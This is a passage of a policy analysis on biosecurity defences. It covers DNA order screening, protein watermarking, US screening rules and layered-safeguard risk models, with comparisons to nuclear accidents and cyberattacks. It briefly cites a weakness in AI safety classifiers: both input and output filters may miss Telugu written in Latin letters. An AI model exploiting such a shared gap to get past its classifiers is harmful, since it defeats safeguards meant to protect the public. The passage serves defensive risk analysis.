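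Records are also useful after an attack, when investigators know what to look for. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it because thieves could not tell which cars had one, even though fewer than 2% did. This is encouraging evidence for deterrence, but the comparison slightly overstates the value of DNA records. Car thieves steal repeatedly, so one arrest prevents many thefts, whereas somebody planning a single attack might never place a second order and might not mind being traced.

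### Design metadata and watermarks

Suppliers have particular trouble with sequences that resemble nothing in nature. They can ask the customer to explain, which takes time, or fill the order without knowing what the sequence is for. *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes that design software record where a sequence came from, how people edited it, and which tools and users were involved. This record would accompany the order, and NTI expects it to reduce both false alarms and misses. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) also lists checking metadata and audit logs before synthesis as a priority.

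Google DeepMind has built a related tool, SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden pattern into an AI-designed protein by changing some of its amino acids while preserving its function. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, a supplier with the right key could confirm that the pattern is there and matches what the customer said. NTI says that a watermark doesn't prevent misuse. If only design tools with good safeguards add the watermark, a sequence that carries it is probably safe.

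Of the customers with both flags, about 1 in 1,100 is dangerous. If 80% of the harmless ones and 10% of the dangerous ones submitted watermarked designs, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a customer is dangerous would fall to about 1 in 8,600 with a valid watermark and rise to about 1 in 240 without one. The supplier could then clear most of the virologists quickly and concentrate on the remaining customers.

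That benefit depends on wide adoption. If 5% of harmless orders carried a watermark and no dangerous ones did, a missing watermark would raise the odds that an order is dangerous by only about 5%. SynthID Bio is still a proof of concept, and many legitimate orders are for natural sequences that no AI tool designed.

### The open letter and American law

In June 2026, life scientists, AI executives and former White House officials called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In the letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signers concede that the evidence on AI and present biological threats is "genuinely mixed" but argue that screening is worth having whatever one thinks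 of AI. They ask suppliers to record orders and sequences so that investigators can trace a threat that passed screening, including one whose parts looked harmless separately.

The White House acted first, issuing a DNA screening policy on 5 November to replace the 2024 framework. The president's order had set a deadline 15 months earlier. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the changes, which take full effect in October 2027.

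| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Those with federal research funds | Those with federal life sciences funds |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Certification, with screening software that the US standards agency, NIST, has verified |
| Order records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
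| DNA printers for laboratories | Checks when a machine is sold | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |

The direct reports could bring together flags from competing suppliers, so an FBI analyst might notice that more than one had flagged the same customer. They would help less with split purchases, because an order that looks harmless is not flagged. Each supplier will have kept its own records, but somebody has to know what to look for before searching eight years of them. NTI's account does not describe adding flags from AI developers.

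The policy also applies only to people who receive federal money. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes many will. Esvelt also warns about purchases split between suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for DNA printers do not cover machines already in use. NIST has to write the standards and test both the software and the suppliers, but Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money for this is assured.

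Certifying DNA suppliers that screen orders can also help attackers identify those that may not. IFP wants attackers to be unsure which suppliers screen, so it warns against publishing lists of those that do. But grant holders have to know which suppliers they may use. A screening law that covered every supplier would remove most of this conflict.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could become the basis of such a law. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one bill that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of DNA printers, whoever the buyer is. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

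Foreign suppliers are another gap, but American buying power may narrow it. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening, alongside separate efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

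### The record of banks and cyber-threat exchanges

Banks have reported suspicious customers to governments for decades. The Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. Among the banks that tracked follow-ups, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that figure held for all 19, roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

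The group wants lighter rules, and follow-up is a narrow measure of usefulness. In a survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, published in 2020 by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, more than 72% said they had used banks' mandatory reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true if a report seldom starts an investigation but often helps one already under way. For DNA orders, that favours keeping good records that investigators can search, rather than sending many urgent alerts.

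The US Department of Homeland Security runs a free service through which companies and agencies share technical signs of cyberattacks, such as hostile internet addresses. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of signs shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency stopped contributing. A similar service for biological warnings could shrink as suddenly if only a few large AI developers contributed to it.

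Neither record includes a miss rate, so neither shows how many crimes the sharing prevented. Bank fraud and hacking are also common enough for investigators to learn from their mistakes, but they can't expect to learn this way from biological attacks.

### Privacy and false accusation

People tell AI models things they would not tell a shop, and a scientist's DNA orders can reveal unpublished work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it is hard to detect abuse without invading privacy or flagging harmless research. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop whose participants supported privacy-preserving methods of sharing information.

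One such method uses cryptography to let two companies compare encrypted lists and learn only which names appear on both. In the worked example, this would reveal about 270 of the roughly 9,700 names that at least one company had flagged, but no conversations or sequences. It cannot solve the matching problem, because both companies must already have checked who their customers are. Those checks intrude on customers' privacy, and people can get past them with stolen identities.

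False accusation is the more serious objection, because about 1,080 innocent customers receive both flags for every dangerous one who does. An innocent researcher may suffer lasting damage if every supplier refuses them or the police visit them. The best reply is to limit what a double flag can lead to. It can justify a question to the customer's institution, but refusals and police visits should wait for stronger evidence. A satisfactory answer should go into the shared record so that nobody has to give it again.

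Sharing can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the DNA supplier flags a customer only because the AI developer already has. An investigator who treats the two flags as independent will put the chance of danger at 1 in 100, when it is still 1 in 10,000. As with the nurses' double-checks, the supplier can prevent this by recording its own verdict before it sees the developer's.

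### Competition law and too many reports

Suppliers that exchange customer lists could use them to divide up the market, and an agreement to refuse the same people could look like a boycott. In 2014, American competition authorities considered a similar worry about companies sharing information on cyber threats and said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break the law. That statement applies only partly here, because a customer's name is more commercially sensitive than the technical signature of a virus. An independent body could hold the warnings about customers, keep prices and volumes out of the system, and let each company decide whether to serve the customer. A law requiring companies to report warning signs would protect them more than any such arrangement.

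The number of reports is harder to control. Companies penalized for reporting too little but not for reporting too much will report nearly everything. In the example, that would be about 10,000 reports a year for one dangerous customer. Esvelt already expects the November policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

Reporting only customers with two flags would cut the total to 270, but half of dangerous customers would have exactly one flag and never be reported. A better rule would store single flags without sharing them and release them when a second one arrives. Storing flags for longer would catch more dangerous customers but also keep more information on innocent people, so legislators would have to set an expiry date.

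### A shared watchlist as a common cause

AI developers and DNA suppliers can start out using shared records as extra evidence and end up relying on them instead of their own checks. Suppose a developer and a supplier each miss 10% of dangerous customers, independently, so that together they miss 1%. To save money, both then stop checking anyone whom a shared list marks as safe. If the list wrongly clears 5% of dangerous customers, the joint miss rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, roughly six times what it was before.

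A shared credential carries this risk by design because it is meant to spare people repeated checks. Someone who steals one or obtains one dishonestly may get past every company that accepts it. Companies could accept it as proof of identity and still judge each request or order themselves, though this would bring back some of the repeated checks.

The November policy creates another common cause of failure by having NIST maintain a single list of dangerous sequences and the method for applying it. A common standard will improve screening at the weakest suppliers, but a sequence missing from the list may pass all of them. NIST plans to test screening software and suppliers with simulated attacks, which should reveal some of these gaps. Suppliers could also keep their own additional checks. If they use the shared list only to flag orders, never to clear them, an omission leaves each supplier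 no worse off than before, provided its staff keep checking for dangerous sequences themselves.

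## A combined estimate with the dependencies included

One calculation can include two of the main reasons layers fail together: attackers differ in skill, and a single event can defeat several layers. All its inputs are invented, so the results show how these dependencies interact, not how large the actual risk is.

Suppose model gating stops no one who is planning a biological attack, because anyone the AI company refuses carries on without AI. Gating still helps by keeping some attackers unskilled, so that 5% of attackers are skilled with gating and 20% without it. The attackers then face two hardening layers, such as checks on DNA orders and checks on purchases of laboratory equipment. As in the earlier two-group example, each layer misses 5% of unskilled attackers and 80% of skilled ones, so the joint miss rate with gating is again 3.4%. Without gating it is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8²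 = 13%.

The third layer is an outbreak response that contains half of all releases. Because it acts on the pathogen rather than the attacker, we assume it works equally well whatever the attacker's skill. It therefore halves both rates, to 1.7% and 6.5%. A third layer like the first two would have lowered the gated rate only to 2.6%, even though such a layer misses 8.75% of attackers on average and the outbreak response misses 50% of releases.

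Finally, suppose that a single event, such as a break-in at a software company that serves all three layers, defeats them all in one attack in 100. The gated rate becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.017 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

| Layers included | With gating | Without gating |
|---|---|---|
| Two hardening layers | 3.4% | 13% |
| Third layer added | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 1% common cause added | 2.7% | 7.4% |

With gating, testing each layer separately and without the shared event would give average miss rates of 8.75%, 8.75% and 50%. Multiplying them gives 0.38%, about a seventh of the combined estimate. Somewhat more than half of the difference comes from the mix of skills, and the rest comes from the common cause.

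The 2.7% estimate also applies only while gating works. If somebody publishes an equally capable open model after six months and the skilled share then rises to 20%, the average for the year is about 5.1%.

### Which inputs matter most

Let s be the skilled share of attackers, u and k the first two layers' miss rates against unskilled and skilled attackers, t the third layer's miss rate, and c the share of attacks in which the common cause defeats everything. Then

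joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × t × [(1 − s) × u² + s × k²]

The table starts from the gated case and changes one input at a time, first halving it and then varying it across a range an analyst might consider plausible.

| Input | Starting value | Joint miss rate if halved | Plausible range | Joint miss rate over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate against skilled attackers (k) | 80% | 1.5% | 60–95% | 2.0–3.4% |
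| Third layer's miss rate (t) | 50% | 1.9% | 30–70% | 2.0–3.4% |
| Skilled share (s) | 5% | 1.9% | 2–20% | 1.8–7.4% |
| Common cause (c) | 1% | 2.2% | 0.1–5% | 1.8–6.6% |
| Miss rate against unskilled attackers (u) | 5% | 2.6% | 2–10% | 2.6–3.1% |

Halving the miss rate against skilled attackers helps most, partly because that rate applies at two layers. Measurement, however, should start with the share of attackers who are skilled and with the common cause, because uncertainty about these changes the estimate most. The miss rate against unskilled attackers matters least, although it is probably the easiest to measure, since novices are easier to recruit for trials than experts.

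The joint miss rate ranges from 0.3%, with all five inputs at the favourable ends of their ranges, to 18%, with all five at the unfavourable ends. The 0.38% from multiplying is therefore close to the best case.

### The same model for a cyberattack

A group planning a biological attack may get one try. A hacker can often make hundreds, each against a different company. Suppose failed tries cost nothing, and that each try by the same attacker has an independent chance of getting past the three layers. Leaving out the common cause, the share of attackers who succeed at least once is:

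| Tries per attacker | With gating | Without gating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 21% |
| 100 | 16% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 77% |

If each attacker gets one try, gating prevents almost three-quarters of successful attacks. If each gets 1,000 tries, it prevents about one in 18, because most unskilled attackers eventually get in too.

When attackers can retry without penalty, the ranking of the inputs also reverses. At 1,000 tries, halving the miss rate against skilled attackers achieves almost nothing, because nearly all of them still succeed. Halving it against unskilled attackers lowers the gated figure from 73% to about 30%. A defender who used the priorities from the biological case would therefore spend money on the wrong input.

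Uneven patching raises the risk further. Suppose patching is one of the first two layers, and its 5% miss rate against unskilled attackers is an average over companies. It misses 1% of these attacks at the 90% of companies that patch promptly and 41% at the rest. An unskilled attacker who scans for late patchers then has about a 1% chance of success per try (0.41 × 0.05 × 0.5) instead of 0.125%. Over 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is 64%, compared with 12% for an attacker who picks companies at random.

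If 1,000 companies use the same software provider, a 1% annual chance of a break-in at that provider could mean a 1% chance that all 1,000 are exposed at once. That averages ten exposed companies a year, but a country could cope with ten break-ins every year much more easily than with 1,000 in one week.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Nuclear engineers have made estimates of this kind for half a century. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and about $4 million. It used event trees and fault trees to combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, within a factor of five. It calculated that 1,000 people were as unlikely to be killed by an accident at any of 100 reactors as by a meteor striking an American population centre.

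The reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record shows only that the rate was probably below 1.5% per reactor per year, because after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). The calculated rate was 300 times lower than that limit, and the difference came from the model.

The commission later asked a group of outside experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it had understated the uncertainty. In one of their examples, three neighbouring control rods, which help shut a reactor down, each fail one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together one time in a trillion,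 but if one failure in 100 takes the other two with it, that rises to one time in a million.

The study took the geometric mean of these two figures, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues saw no good reason to prefer either average, and considered the lower of the two original figures absurd. Anyone who picks a number between two guesses about how dependent some safeguards are is doing what the study did.

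Seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed how systems designed to be independent could fail together. The plant had broken rules on keeping cables apart, so the fire could disable safety systems that were meant to back each other up. Four pressure valves failed after five and a half hours because the air tank they shared ran out. The study treated the timing as random and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the study's reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on one full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

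The staff at Browns Ferry saved the reactor by improvising. The study took little account of that kind of adaptability, so some of its estimates may have been too high. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the review with earlier ones by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study's results were most likely quite pessimistic. The model above also leaves out improvisation.

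The study's ranking of dangers was more useful than its figure for overall risk. In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a new policy. The commission no longer considered that figure reliable, but it wanted the method used more widely, especially to compare designs. Two months later, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that regulators were neglecting one of the study's main findings, the importance of small leaks and human error.

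### Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the site. Hirose (2024) lists 12 emergency diesel generators, of which 11 failed. If each had had an independent 1-in-20 chance of failing (an invented rate), the chance of losing at least 11 would have been about one in 18 trillion.

The cause was foreseeable. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues included floods and tsunamis in a list of eight common causes, and argued that the main protection had to come from dealing with each one directly. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had higher estimates of tsunami height before the accident but took no interim measures, according to the International Business Times account of an investigation by the UN's nuclear agency. An article republished by ICSF, a group that supports fishworkers, says the generators, battery rooms and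 switchgear all lacked protection from such a flood. Adding generators in the same place would have reduced the calculated risk without much changing the real risk.

In the combined model, this kind of error would appear as a common-cause term of 0.1% that should have been 5%. Testing each layer separately would never reveal it, so someone has to check what the layers share and act on the findings.

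### The objection to long chains of guesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objects to the whole approach. *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Its example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

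Part of the problem is that forecasters don't update their estimates enough. Someone who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, just as an attacker who has passed two layers is probably skilled. Forecasters are also reluctant to write down high probabilities. Suppose a skilled attacker has a 95% chance at each of six steps, given success so far, but a cautious analyst writes 80%. The analyst will estimate a 26% chance that the attacker completes all six, when the actual chance is 74%.

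Listing many layers of protection can make an attack seem less likely than it is. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which listing many events, any one of which is enough, can make the outcome seem too likely. If an attacker has ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 26%. An analyst who overestimates each route's chance at 10% gets 65%.

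Multiplying the probabilities is correct when each one assumes success at the earlier stages, so Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that people should not reason like this at all. A single overall guess depends on the same assumptions but doesn't show them. Silver's critics could say where his forecast went wrong because it gave six separate numbers. Similarly, anyone who doubts that gating keeps the skilled share at 5% can change that number in the combined model and see how the result changes.

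Darapaneni and colleagues similarly defend multiplying miss rates as a starting point, because it shows which attacks only one safeguard can stop and which none can. They also name some dependencies to look for next. For instance, if an input classifier cannot read Telugu written in Latin letters, the output classifier probably can't either.

A useful check is to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds both from the chain and by direct judgment. Suppose the chain gives 0.38%, but experienced investigators expect 30 of 1,000 attacks (3%) to succeed. The investigators may be wrong, but the gap is a reason to look for a dependence that the chain left out.

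### Ranges, bounds and thresholds

Lewis and colleagues recommended giving bounds instead of a single figure where data were as poor as for the control rods, and carrying those bounds through the rest of the calculation. The bounds have to be narrow enough to be useful.

Suppose an analyst knows the three separate miss rates (8.75%, 8.75% and 50%) and that a common cause defeats all three layers in 1% of attacks, but knows nothing about attackers' skill. The joint miss rate cannot be below 1%, which rules out the 0.38% obtained by multiplying the three rates. It also cannot exceed 9.7% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0875), the rate if the other two layers catch nothing that one of the 8.75% layers misses. If testers then run the same attackers against the first two layers and find that 3.4% pass both, the upper bound falls to 4.4%. This one paired test removes more than half of the range, and the analyst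 doesn't have to guess how many attackers are skilled.

Sampling is another method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* represents each cyber scenario as a Bayesian network and draws samples from it to get a spread of results. The spread is more informative than two extremes, but it can be too narrow if the samples treat errors in the inputs as independent. An analyst who is too optimistic about one layer may well be too optimistic about the others.

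Comparisons are often more reliable than totals when the inputs are uncertain, which is why the nuclear commission kept allowing them. If gating does keep the skilled share at 5% instead of 20%, it prevents between 15 and 95 successful attacks per 1,000, depending on where the other four inputs fall in their ranges. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but gating helps across the whole range.

Other comparisons depend on an uncertain input, and for these the useful figure is the value of that input at which the decision changes. Suppose a government can afford either to halve the first two layers' miss rate against skilled attackers or to halve the frequency of the common cause. With the other inputs at their starting values, halving the frequency of the common cause is better if it affects more than about 2.4% of attacks. The government can make this choice without knowing the joint miss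 rate, as long as it knows whether the common cause is above or below that threshold. An audit of what the layers share might be enough to find out.
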